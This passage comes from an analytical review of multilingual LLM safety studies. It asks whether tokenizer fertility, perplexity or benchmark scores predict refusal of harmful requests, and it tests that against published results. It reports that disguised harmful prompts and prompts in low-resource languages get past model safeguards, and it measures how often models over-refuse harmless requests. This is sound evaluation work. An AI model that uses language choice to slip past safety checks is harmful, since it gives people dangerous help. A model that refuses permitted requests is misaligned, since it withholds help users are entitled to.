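Shah and colleagues then compared each model's agreement rates with its tokenizer's fertility. The two had a strong positive correlation in Mistral and Qwen but not in Gemma 3 or Sarvam-M. They attribute the exceptions to these two models' tokenizers, which handle Indian scripts efficiently. Fertility and agreement are both low in languages that use those scripts, but both rise sharply in Khmer and Lao. The researchers call this causal evidence that safety depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

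### What the agreement rates can support

That explanation doesn't fit the missing correlation. If low fertility made Sarvam-M safer in Hindi and high fertility made it less safe in Khmer, fertility and agreement should still rise together across its 38 languages. They don't, which suggests that something else separates the languages Sarvam-M handles well from the rest. Training data is the obvious candidate, because Sarvam-M has both specialized data and a specialized tokenizer, and Shah and colleagues did not vary them separately.

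Their main regressions don't settle the matter either, because they don't include fertility. The first version predicts each language's agreement rate from its resource tier alone, with an R² between 0.324 and 0.716 depending on the model. The second adds language family and script, and R² rises to between 0.610 and 0.905. Shah and colleagues take the increase as a sign that structural properties of languages matter. But 13 of the 38 languages each have a script that no other language in the data uses, and a regression with a separate term for each script would fit those 13 perfectly even if the rates were random. The paper shows the correlations with fertility in scatter plots but gives no coefficients for them in the text.

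Fertility is a doubtful measure here because Shah and colleagues identify words by looking for spaces, which Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not put between words. Fertility in these languages is therefore very high regardless of the tokenizer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports tokens per character to avoid this problem. Chinese, Japanese and Thai also lack spaces between words but are in the high-resource tier, so the error could have strengthened or weakened the correlation.

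The outcome is also not a close measure of refusal. More than half the topics are neutral, and agreeing with a user about a topic such as diet does not help anyone do harm. Even on the safety-critical topics, the test shows only which of two scripted replies is more probable under the model, and the model might write neither when generating its own reply.

Two further problems are inferred from the scoring formula and the table, not shown by experiment. The first is that fertility may affect the measurement, because each reply's total loss is divided by its number of tokens. The comparison would not change if a tokenizer split both replies into three times as many tokens, but tokenizers don't split all words equally. Suppose the agreeing reply has a total loss of 30 nats and the declining reply 28, so the model finds the declining reply more likely as a whole. In English, each reply has 12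 tokens, so the losses per token are 2.50 and 2.33, and the declining reply wins. In another language, the total losses are the same, but the tokenizer splits the agreeing reply into 40 tokens and the declining one into 30. The losses per token are then 0.75 and 0.93, so the agreeing reply wins, although the model's preference between the two replies has not changed.

The bias could favour either reply, but there is some reason to expect it to favour agreement. In the examples that Shah and colleagues give, the agreeing reply tends to repeat more of the user's own words, and a model can copy words without having learned what they mean. Once it has copied the first token of a repeated word, the remaining tokens add almost no loss, and words in a high-fertility language have more of these tokens. Dividing by length is still useful because comparing total loss would put the longer reply at a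 disadvantage. Shah and colleagues could check for the bias by testing whether the difference in token counts between the two replies predicts which one has the lower loss per token.

The other problem is that a model with no preference would score 50%, and every model in the table is closer to 50% in the third tier than in the first. Suppose a model understands 40% of prompts in some language, prefers the agreeing reply in 20% of those, and picks arbitrarily in the rest. Its agreement rate would be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 38%, close to Gemma's 39.2%, even though the model had not become more agreeable. Arbitrary picks can't explain rates above 70%, which would require either a real preference for agreeing or a bias like the one from copied words.

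A loss of preference would still be worrying, and it would fit the view that safety behaviour disappears along with understanding. But it would not show that the model gives more harmful answers when it writes its own replies. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could score the same two replies after an unrelated prompt. If the agreeing reply still scored higher, the user's opinion would have little to do with the preference.

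### Five languages and one index

A much smaller test did measure refusal. In May 2026 Khalid Yusuf Dahir, an independent researcher and native Somali speaker, published *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes* on his personal blog. He sent 15 harmful prompts to Llama 3 8B in each of five languages, 75 trials in all. He also scored each language on what he calls a Language Resource Index, which averages standardized measures of the amount of web text, tokenizer fertility (with its sign reversed), and coverage in well-known multilingual benchmarks.

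| Language | Index | Refusals out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.98 | 15 |
| French | +0.62 | 15 |
| Arabic | −0.18 | 14 |
| Swahili | −0.40 | 7 |
| Somali | −1.02 | 0 |

Dahir reports a rank correlation of 0.97 with a p-value of 0.005, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the index and refusal were unrelated. Two of the five languages have the same refusal count, so there are 5! ÷ 2 = 60 ways to assign the counts to the languages. Only two of these give a correlation this strong, the one that follows the order of the index and the one that reverses it. The exact p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 60, or about 0.033. The reported 0.005 matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for samples this small. Even without the tie, there would be only 120 orderings, so an exact rank correlation test on five languages cannot give a two-sided p-value below about 0.017.

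A p-value of 0.033 is still some evidence of a relation, but not much evidence about fertility, which is one of three components of the index. All three measure how well served a language is, and five languages are too few to separate them. Dahir also measured fertility with an OpenAI tokenizer, not the one Llama 3 uses.

The refusal counts are uncertain too. Seven refusals out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 70%. Dahir reviewed the AI-drafted translations with only a surface knowledge of Swahili, and he calls Swahili the weakest part of the study. The Somali refusal count is more reliable, but zero refusals does not mean 15 harmful answers, because the model failed to understand ten of the prompts.

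### Four models in Somali

Dahir (2026) followed the pilot with a larger test of Somali alone. *SomaliBench Eval* gave each of four open models 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali, plus 50 harmless requests in Somali. The harmless requests measure ability in Somali separately from safety. Dahir read the replies to them himself and recorded how many were on topic.

| Model | Fertility in Somali | On-topic replies to harmless Somali requests | Refusal of harmful requests, English | Refusal of harmful requests, Somali |
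|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.20 | 62% | 100% | 60% |
| Aya 23 8B | 2.34 | 22% | 83% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.49 | 6% | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.51 | 0% | 96% | 25% |

The four models rank in the same order on fertility as on ability to stay on topic in Somali. The comprehension argument predicts this, though the differences in fertility are small and there are only four models. The order is different for refusal. Gemma ranks first on all three measures, but Aya, second on fertility and ability, refuses least, and Qwen, last on both, refuses second most. The rank correlation between on-topic replies and refusal is only 0.2. Dahir concludes that low fertility alone does not predict whether refusal carries over from English.

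The results partly support the idea that q stays the same across languages. Most Somali replies that were not refusals were too unclear to classify as harmful compliance. Among the replies that could be classified as either refusals or harmful compliance, 85.7% of Gemma's and 86.2% of Qwen's were refusals, not far below their English rates. Only 7 of Llama's 19 were refusals, although it had refused every prompt in English. A classifiable reply is only a rough sign that the model understood the prompt, but weaker understanding does not seem to fully explain Llama's lower refusal rate.

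Qwen's refusals also fit the view poorly. It gave no on-topic reply to 50 harmless requests, yet it refused a quarter of the harmful ones. It also refused 12% of the harmless requests, so some of its refusals of harmful requests were probably indiscriminate. The rest suggest that a model may need less understanding to recognize harm than to answer a question. A few familiar words might be enough, and Somali borrows many technical terms from English. But such words don't guarantee a refusal. In the earlier pilot, the five Somali prompts that Llama 3 complied with were the ones containing English loanwords.

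Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, so g is not always close to zero. Aya refused 34% of the harmless Somali requests. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, an older seven-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. If a model behaves like this in a language it handles badly, its refusal rate there could be high, whereas a developer relying on fertility would predict a low one.

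### When the grader is weak in the same languages

Grader errors can also produce a correlation between language ability and refusal. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two automated graders on replies in ten African languages. A general-purpose grader found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the languages, while a grader built for the study found more. The general-purpose grader had no specific training in African languages and could read only 512 tokens, so it may have missed the end of long replies.

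Both weaknesses would make measured refusal rates correlate with tokenizer fertility even if every model refused equally often in every language. Languages with little text are hard for both the grader and the model, and a reply in a high-fertility language reaches 512 tokens after fewer words. A regression fitted to refusal rates from such a grader would partly predict the grader's mistakes.

Poor translation of the prompts may also contribute to the pattern, but it seems to matter less. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, compared automatic ratings of translation quality with how often models answered safely. Better translations were only weakly associated with safer answers, with rank correlations of about 0.11 to 0.21. A few translations were bad enough to change what the prompt asked for, and those account for some of the most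 extreme results.

### Direct tests of perplexity and benchmark scores

No study appears to have compared perplexity or bits per byte with refusal rates across languages. The comprehension argument gives good reason to expect a relation, and the data would not be hard to collect for open models. For now, a developer who uses perplexity to predict refusal is relying on that argument alone.

The one direct test of this view using general benchmark scores is *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which covered ten leading models in ten languages, one for each of ten countries. The researchers wrote harmful requests that fitted local conditions, disguised them to get past the models' safeguards, and recorded how often each model gave at least partial help. They then compared this rate with the model's score in the same language on Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam in many subjects.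 Across the 100 model-language pairs, the correlation was −0.47, meaning that higher scores tended to go with fewer successful attacks.

Most of that relation comes from differences between models. On average, 98.8% of the attacks on Mistral Large 3 succeeded, and the rate was at least 96.7% in every language. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average was 2.8% and the highest rate in any language was 9.1%. A correlation pooled across models like these mainly shows that models with better exam scores tend to be harder to attack, not that a given model is safer in the languages it knows better.

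Choi and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's average and each language's average from the scores, and found a correlation of −0.03 between the remaining differences in ability and safety. If a model did better in Korean than its own average and other models' Korean scores would suggest, it was no safer in Korean than expected.

This does not rule out every useful relation, because removing the language averages also removes whatever all ten models have in common. If every model were both weaker and less safe in Arabic, the −0.03 would not reflect it. The averages give the view mixed support. Attacks succeeded least often in English (34.5%) and most often in Arabic (57.0%), as the view would predict, but they succeeded less often in Indonesian (38.7%) and Turkish (39.1%) than in French (43.6%), German (43.9%) and Spanish (48.3%). The requests differed between countries, which may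 explain part of this. None of the ten languages is low-resource, so the test leaves out the range where the comprehension argument is most plausible.

*MAPS* (2025) reports a similar result for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Across 11 languages other than English, the drop in an agent's task performance did not clearly correlate with the drop in its resistance to attacks.

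### Models that do worse in English

If weak ability were the main cause of weak safety, models should be safest in English, which they know best. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a much larger scale, with 315 harmful prompts in ten languages and ten answers to each prompt. They tested closed models from five families in 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks words. In 22 of the 61, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers.

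The 22 configurations are not independent, because they include the same models at several settings. They are all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. The difference is large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the comprehension view predicts. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same pattern, but fewer of these were from Grok and eight were from GPT.

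Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it failed to understand the harmful requests. They found incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers, and English remained six to nine points worse than each low-resource language. A developer who fitted a line to GPT's results and applied it to Grok could be wrong about the direction of the relation between language ability and safety.

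A defender of the view can reply that these models understand all ten languages well enough to recognize an obvious request for harm. If u is close to 1 in every language, differences in refusal must come from q, which the comprehension argument doesn't explain. This reply is reasonable, and it fits *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which human annotators found safeguards in other languages only slightly weaker than in English. But it limits the view to languages that a model understands poorly, and which languages those are will change as models improve.

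Dahir argues from his pilot that safety training fails abruptly below a threshold of exposure to a language. *Minionese* (2026), a test of 18 languages in four resource tiers, also found an abrupt change in safety between the second and third tiers in every model. But it counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so the change may partly reflect models no longer understanding the prompts. The rates for Dahir's five languages are uncertain enough that a gradual decline would fit them about as well as a sudden drop.

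Either shape is a problem for a developer whose data come from well-served languages. In Dahir's pilot, refusal rates in English, French and Arabic were 100%, 100% and 93%. A straight line fitted to those three rates against his index predicts 92% for Swahili and 89% for Somali. The measured rates were 47% and 0%. The index ranked the languages correctly, but data from the three best-served languages gave almost no indication of how far refusal would fall.

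## The view that weak ability also limits harm

In Dahir's pilot, Llama 3 refused none of the 15 harmful prompts in Somali, but it complied with only five and failed to understand the other ten. Weak ability can therefore make a model less likely to recognize and decline a harmful request, but also less likely to produce a usable answer. On this view, refusal and harmful compliance need separate predictions, and a proxy that works for one may fail for the other.

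Two equations express the argument:

refusal rate = u × r

harmful-compliance rate = u × (1 − r) × a

As before, u is the share of harmful requests that the model understands. The term r, which the earlier equation called q, is the share of understood requests that the model declines. The new term, a, is the share of understood but not declined requests that get a usable harmful answer. In the remaining replies, the model either doesn't understand the request or tries to help and fails.

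Here are four invented languages, from one the model has mastered to one it barely knows:

| Language | u | r | a | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 54% | 28.8% | 17.2% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 18% | 21.0% | 61.0% |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2% | 3.6% | 94.4% |

Refusal falls steadily from A to D, while harmful compliance rises sharply and then falls. A proxy that ranked the four languages perfectly by ability would have a rank correlation of 1 with refusal and −0.2 with harmful compliance.

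A better model can also be more dangerous in a weak language. Suppose a new version improves enough to move a language from D's position to C's. Refusal rises from 2% to 18%, so a developer who tracked only refusals would record an improvement. But harmful compliance also rises, from 3.6% to 21%, because u × a grows 7.5-fold while the share of understood requests that the model doesn't decline falls only from 0.9 to 0.7. Moving from B to A instead lowers harmful compliance, because u × a grows by only about a third while the share not declined drops from 0.4 to 0.02. A developer can't predict from an ability measure alone which of these changes will occur.

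Weak ability can put a ceiling on harmful compliance, which can't exceed u × a however rarely the model declines. That ceiling is 4% in D and 72% in B. A developer could estimate u and a from harmless requests, if the model handles harmful ones about as well.

The equations also assume that a model never declines a request it doesn't understand. If it declined 60% of such requests in D, refusal would rise from 2% to 50%, but harmful compliance would stay at 3.6%.

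### Irrelevant replies from GPT-4 and Llama 2

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured two of the three terms in *The Language Barrier*. They machine-translated harmful English prompts, collected GPT-4's replies and translated them back into English. They then used GPT-4 to sort the replies as harmful, refusals or irrelevant. Their "following rate", the share of replies that were relevant, estimates u. Their "harmful rate" leaves irrelevant replies out of the total, so it corresponds to 1 − r. They did not measure a, because they counted an on-topic reply with harmful content as harmful even if it was too poor to use.

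In nine high-resource languages, nearly all of GPT-4's replies were relevant and about 1% of those were harmful. In nine low-resource languages, 74% were relevant and 30% of those were harmful. Multiplying the two rates for each language shows that, of all replies in the low-resource languages, about 52% were refusals, 22% were harmful and 26% were irrelevant.

The same calculation gives a different pattern for the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an older Meta model. Its refusals fell from roughly 60% of all replies in high-resource languages to 16% in low-resource ones, but its harmful replies also fell, from roughly 30% to 21%. GPT-4 also refused less in low-resource languages, but it gave more harmful replies there. A developer who predicted harmful compliance from refusal alone would have wrongly expected it to rise for Llama 2.

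Shen and colleagues tested both models in five of the low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu:

| Model | Relevant replies | Harmful share of relevant replies | Harmful share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 30% | 21% |
| Llama 2 chat | 37% | 57% | 21% |

GPT-4 was about half as likely to comply with a request it understood, but it understood about twice as many. These differences cancelled out, so GPT-4 was no safer in these languages despite being far more capable.

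Shen and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with ALMA, a version trained further on multilingual text, including some in low-resource languages. After the same safety fine-tuning, slightly more of ALMA's replies in low-resource languages were relevant (29.8% compared with 28.2%), and slightly fewer of those relevant replies were harmful (68.2% compared with 70.6%). Shen and colleagues conclude that the extra text improves both relevance and safety. But harmful replies made up about 20% of all replies for both models. Differences this small may be noise, but they don't suggest that the extra text reduced the overall share of harmful replies.

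These figures depend heavily on machine translation, because the instruction-following rate reflects both how well the model understands a prompt and how well the prompt was translated. Shen and colleagues had no budget for a high-quality human evaluation of the labels.

Deng and colleagues used human translations for their main test and gave unrelated or incoherent replies a separate "invalid" label. They divided the number of unsafe replies by all replies, including invalid ones, so a model's failures to understand prompts lowered its unsafe rate. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 28.3% in Bengali but averaged 8.3% in the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, below its 11.3% average for medium-resource languages. GPT-4 averaged 8.9% in Swahili and Javanese, about twice its medium-resource average. If harm rises and then falls as ability weakens, that could explain why only ChatGPT,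 the weaker model, had a lower rate in these two languages, but two languages are too few to establish this pattern.

### Understanding the request and writing the answer

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured comprehension by asking models to summarize in English the goal of each harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters succeeded on 99.2% of English requests, but their success rate ranged from 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Two larger open models and four closed ones succeeded on 60.1% to 94.7% of requests in those languages.

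In the main experiment, each harmful request came with the address of an English web page that contained help with it. The model could fetch the page and, if it did, wrote an answer. For each model, the table gives the share of fetched pages that led to a harmful answer and the share of all requests that did. The second figure is the first multiplied by the share of pages the model fetched.

| Models | Harmful once fetched, English | Harmful once fetched, four weaker languages | Share of all requests, English | Share of all requests, four weaker languages |
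|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14B | 64.3% | 52.7% | 39% | 48% |
| Open, 27–31B | 56.0% | 62.8% | 19% | 25% |
| Closed | 46.5% | 60.7% | 18% | 43% |

Once the small models had fetched the page, they gave fewer harmful answers in the weaker languages than in English because they more often failed to produce a usable answer. These failures rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0% of replies, while refusals stayed near 25%. This is the protective effect that the view describes. But the small models also fetched the page for 92.1% of requests in the weaker languages, up from 61.7% in English, so harmful answers rose as a share of all requests.

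The equations also make understanding a condition for harm, but this experiment suggests an exception. Excluding copyright requests, the small models gave harmful answers to 53.7% of the weaker-language requests whose goal they had failed to summarize. The English page probably supplied what the models had missed in the request. The summaries and answers came from separate runs, so a model may also have understood some requests in one run but not the other.

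Another experiment comes close to isolating *a*. It kept the request in English and the page in translation, and varied whether the instructions required an answer in English or in the page's language. Requiring Igbo or Swahili reduced the small models' rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points, mainly because of one model, Qwen 2.5 3B. An automated audit of the small models' non-harmful answers in these two languages classed only 17.9% as refusals, and 79.2% as failures or as declining because of the language. For the closed models, requiring Igbo or Swahili made no clear difference, but requiring Chinese or Hindi raised the rate by 12.3 points.

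A model's poor writing in a language limits harm only if the model has to answer in that language. When requests were in Igbo or Swahili and the models could choose which language to answer in, the small models answered in English 71% of the time. A user who can read English or has a translation program would still get a usable answer. For such models, an estimate of *a* based on how well they write Swahili would be too low.

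### Refusals in South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* seems to show that weaker ability in a language can make models refuse more often. It tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, and refusal rates were high in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu, which have less text online than Hindi. But the rate for each language covers all 500 prompts, including 125 harmless controls, so it doesn't show whether the models refused more of the harmful requests.

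Separate refusal rates for harmless prompts are available only for the ten model-language pairs where they were highest. These show that some of the extra refusals were of harmless prompts. Mistral refused 77 of the 125 harmless control prompts in Punjabi (61.6%), which alone adds 15 points to its combined refusal rate. Llama 4 refused 23.2% of the controls in Telugu. However, the second-highest rate, 33.6%, was for Qwen 1.5 in Hindi, one of the best-served languages in the set. In Odia, 53.8% of Qwen's replies across all prompts were labelled "ambiguous". Qwen may have been able to refuse in Hindi but often unable to give any clear reply in Odia.

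The labels limit what *IndicSafe* can show about harm. "Unsafe" includes factually incorrect replies, so a weak model that gets a harmless question wrong can appear dangerous. "Safe" includes appropriate refusals, so the "refusal" label doesn't count every refusal. "Ambiguous" includes incomplete replies, and the test cut every reply off after 200 tokens, which hold fewer words in a high-fertility language, so the ambiguous rate could rise with fertility even if the model understood every prompt.

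*IndicSafe* includes a tokenizer study, but it doesn't test whether fertility, the average number of tokens per word, predicts the models' behaviour. Its researchers ran 5,000 prompts through the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R and found no unknown tokens in any of the 12 languages. From this they infer that gaps in script coverage did not cause the differences in safety. Neither tokenizer belongs to any of the ten tested models, so the average of 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word doesn't indicate how finely Mistral or Qwen splits Odia.

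### Scoring refusal and usefulness separately

Some newer tests avoid part of this confusion. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) records whether a model refused each harmful prompt, scores the reply for harmfulness, and measures over-refusal with a separate set of harmless prompts. One model refused harmful prompts about equally often in every language, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in 11 other languages. Another model refused too few harmful prompts outside English, and a single combined score would not have distinguished the two problems.

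*AfriGuard* has an automated judge score safety and language quality separately, with a label for "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model gave no harmful help only because its reply was poor. In three languages, human reviewers agreed with 87% or more of the judge's labels. Here are the scores of three of the ten models, averaged over ten African languages:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
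|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

A reply that is harmless only because it is incoherent earns no credit for safety, so Llama's safety score of 32.2 does not mean that it gave harmful answers to two-thirds of the prompts. The score is closer to a refusal rate than to the inverse of a harmful-compliance rate. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between safety and language quality in African languages is 0.93, but this scoring rule makes a strong correlation likely.

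Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than refusal. In an audit of 185 replies, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* found that two automated judges agreed with human labels more closely on refusal than on unsafe compliance. A prediction of harmful compliance will therefore look less accurate than an equally good prediction of refusal when such judges label the replies.

### Whether the effect matters for strong models

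The main objection is that the strongest current models rarely fail to understand requests. GPT-5.6 Luna writes well in ten African languages, including Wolof and Twi, which have very little text online, and Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that refusals in most languages gave reasons or suggested ethical alternatives, which a model could hardly do without understanding the request. If u and a are both close to 1, harmful compliance is 1 − r, so one prediction covers both refusal and harmful compliance. Weak ability would then limit harm mainly in small models and in languages with even less online text than Wolof.

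This objection is convincing for the models and languages it covers, but many developers build on small open models. Also, if a model now fails harmlessly in a language, a later version may understand requests in that language before it reliably refuses harmful ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured refusal of harmful and harmless requests separately, and found that open models often answered both kinds in low-resource languages. These models could follow instructions in the language but often didn't refuse harmful requests, much as in language B. Similarly, the closed models in the retrieval experiment understood most requests in the four weaker languages, and the share of requests that led to a harmful answer rose from 18% to 43%.

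## The view that safety training decides the result

A model can understand a harmful request and still answer it. It declines a share r of the harmful requests it understands. Developers set r mostly in safety training, after the model has learned to predict text in pretraining. They show the model how to decline harmful requests, or adjust it so that safe replies become more likely than unsafe ones. Developers train on different requests and languages, and they disagree about what a model should refuse. Fertility, perplexity and benchmark scores measure none of these choices. On this view, how well a model handles Amharic is a poor guide to how often it will refuse harmful requests in that language.

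### One tokenizer, many refusal rates

Developers normally choose a model's tokenizer before pretraining and keep it through every later stage. Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after safety training therefore split an Amharic sentence into the same tokens and have the same fertility, so a regression on fertility predicts the same refusal rate for all of them. If one checkpoint refuses 10% of harmful requests in Amharic and another refuses 90%, that prediction must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points for one of them.

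The argument also applies to single-token retention and every other tokenizer measure. It applies even more widely to a language's share of Common Crawl, which is the same for every model. But it doesn't apply to perplexity, translation ability or benchmark scores, because safety training could change all three. Those proxies would still fail in the same way if safety training changed how often a model refuses but had little effect on its ability.

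### Safety training that hardly changes ability

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They further trained the chat versions, which already refused most harmful requests in English, on 2,835 requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply in English. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard method for such pairs, makes the safe reply more probable relative to the unsafe one.

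Bu and colleagues added a second goal, which uses translations of the requests but no replies in the other languages. The model reads the same request in ten languages. The method takes the activations at the last token of each version, passes them through a simple linear map, scales each result to length one and puts the ten results side by side as the columns of a matrix. The singular values of the matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ..., describe how far the columns spread out along perpendicular directions. If all ten columns point the same way, σ₁ is √10 and the others are zero. Training adds the penalty

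penalty = −ln [exp(σ₁ ÷ t) ÷ sum of exp(σⱼ ÷ t) over all j]

where t is a constant. The penalty shrinks as σ₁ grows relative to the rest. The idea is that if the model represents a Swahili request almost as it represents the English one, what it has learned about declining in English should carry over.

Here are the results for Qwen, in percent. The last two columns are scores on MMLU, an exam in English, and MMMLU-lite, a smaller version in other languages.

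| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safe replies, English | Safe replies, Bengali | Safe replies, Swahili | Safe replies, ten languages | English exam | Multilingual exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 93.3 | 53.3 | 6.1 | 59.6 | 76.4 | 55.2 |
| DPO in English | 99.4 | 70.6 | 7.2 | 66.4 | 76.2 | 54.6 |
| DPO with the penalty | 99.4 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.9 | 76.3 | 52.7 |

Qwen's share of safe replies in Swahili rose by 87 points, while its English exam score moved by less than a tenth of a point and its multilingual exam score fell by 2.5 points. Gemma's average share of safe replies rose from 81.8% to 96.8%, and its multilingual exam score rose by 5.4 points. Both models became much safer, although only Gemma improved on the multilingual exam.

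Bu and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which share the larger model's tokenizer. The three sizes, each taken before training, after DPO and after DPO with the penalty, give nine checkpoints with the same fertility in Swahili. Their safety rates range from 6.1% to 92.8%. A prediction based on fertility alone would be the same for all nine, so it would be wrong by at least 43 points for at least one of them.

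The low Swahili safety figures are partly a product of the grading. The grader scored replies from 0 to 10 for safety, but its instructions also asked for helpfulness, so it may have marked useless replies as unsafe. On MultiJail, the test by Deng and colleagues, attacks on the original Qwen succeeded in Swahili only 30.8% of the time. A rival training method left Qwen's Swahili safety rate at 4.4% on the first test but cut successful Swahili attacks on MultiJail to 0.3%, which is hard to explain unless the first test's grader was marking replies down for something other than harm. Training with the penalty cut successful attacks to 0.6%. This training did make Qwen safer in Swahili, but the improvement was about 30 points on MultiJail, compared with 87 on the first test.

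The main results also leave out over-refusal, which neither the two safety tests nor a multiple-choice exam would reveal.

### When ability falls and safety rises

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured over-refusal in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They removed the words that made English requests harmful, translated what was left and had a model fill the gaps in each language with either harmful or innocent words. This produced harmful and harmless prompts with the same phrasing. They then trained open models on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, and applied DPO afterwards. The table gives rates in percent before and after training, with the safety figures averaged over many languages. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

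| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Ability was less stable here than in Qwen. Only the first Apertus model kept its MMLU score, and all four got worse at mathematics. All four still became harder to attack, whereas the capability view would predict less safety after a loss of ability. Both exams are in English, so ability in other languages may have changed by a different amount.

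As Olmo improved, it also began to refuse a fifth of the harmless requests. The true rate of over-refusal is probably lower, since native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Llama's over-refusal barely changed, so indiscriminate refusal can't explain the drop in successful attacks on it.

Other training methods gave similar results. *MPO* (2025) describes a way to make a model's preference for safe replies as strong in other languages as in its dominant one, and reports no loss of general multilingual ability in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better safety in low-resource languages and stable exam and mathematics scores, although only four of the ten tested languages were in the training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that editing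 some of a model's weights directly, without training, reduced unsafe replies and largely preserved multilingual exam scores.

The choice of training languages also matters. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even against the kinds of harm it covered. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. A developer might therefore learn more about safety in Amharic from whether the training included a related language than from fertility, but this is a guess based on a few European pairs. But Neuwinger and colleagues found that languages missing from their training data improved almost as much as those in it, so a developer could not have used a list of training languages to tell which ones improved.

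### Separating the model from the language

These experiments show what safety training can do to a single model, while Zhang and colleagues compared models that people already use. They tested 61 configurations of 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and collected about 1.9 million responses in ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two people checked 300 of its safe-or-unsafe labels, and one agreed with 93% of them and the other with 97%.

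A plain rate of unsafe answers mixes up the model, the prompt and the language. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here the models are the students, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

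| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | model | how safe the model is in general |
| δ | model and language | how much safer or less safe the model is in this language |
| β | prompt | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | language | how much harder the language makes every prompt |
| τ | prompt and language | how much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict |
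| α | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In an invented example, a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has β = −1 and α = 2. In English the bracket is 2, and the probability of a safe reply is σ(4), or 98%. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the bracket falls to 1.5 and the probability to σ(3), or 95%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1 in Swahili, the bracket falls to 0.5 and the probability to σ(1), or 73%.

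Resource level could help predict γ, since both are properties of the language alone. A proxy measured on the model itself might also help predict δ. If safety training decides the result, most of the predictable differences should come from θ and δ, and δ should differ between developers.

The equation can't fully separate the two language terms. Adding the same amount to γ for Swahili and to every model's δ for Swahili leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the replies alone can't show whether Swahili is a hard language or all the models are weak in it. The estimates therefore depend partly on the assumptions used in the fit. Differences between models in the same language aren't affected, and they vary by developer. GPT and Claude models were less safe in other languages than in English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were slightly safer.

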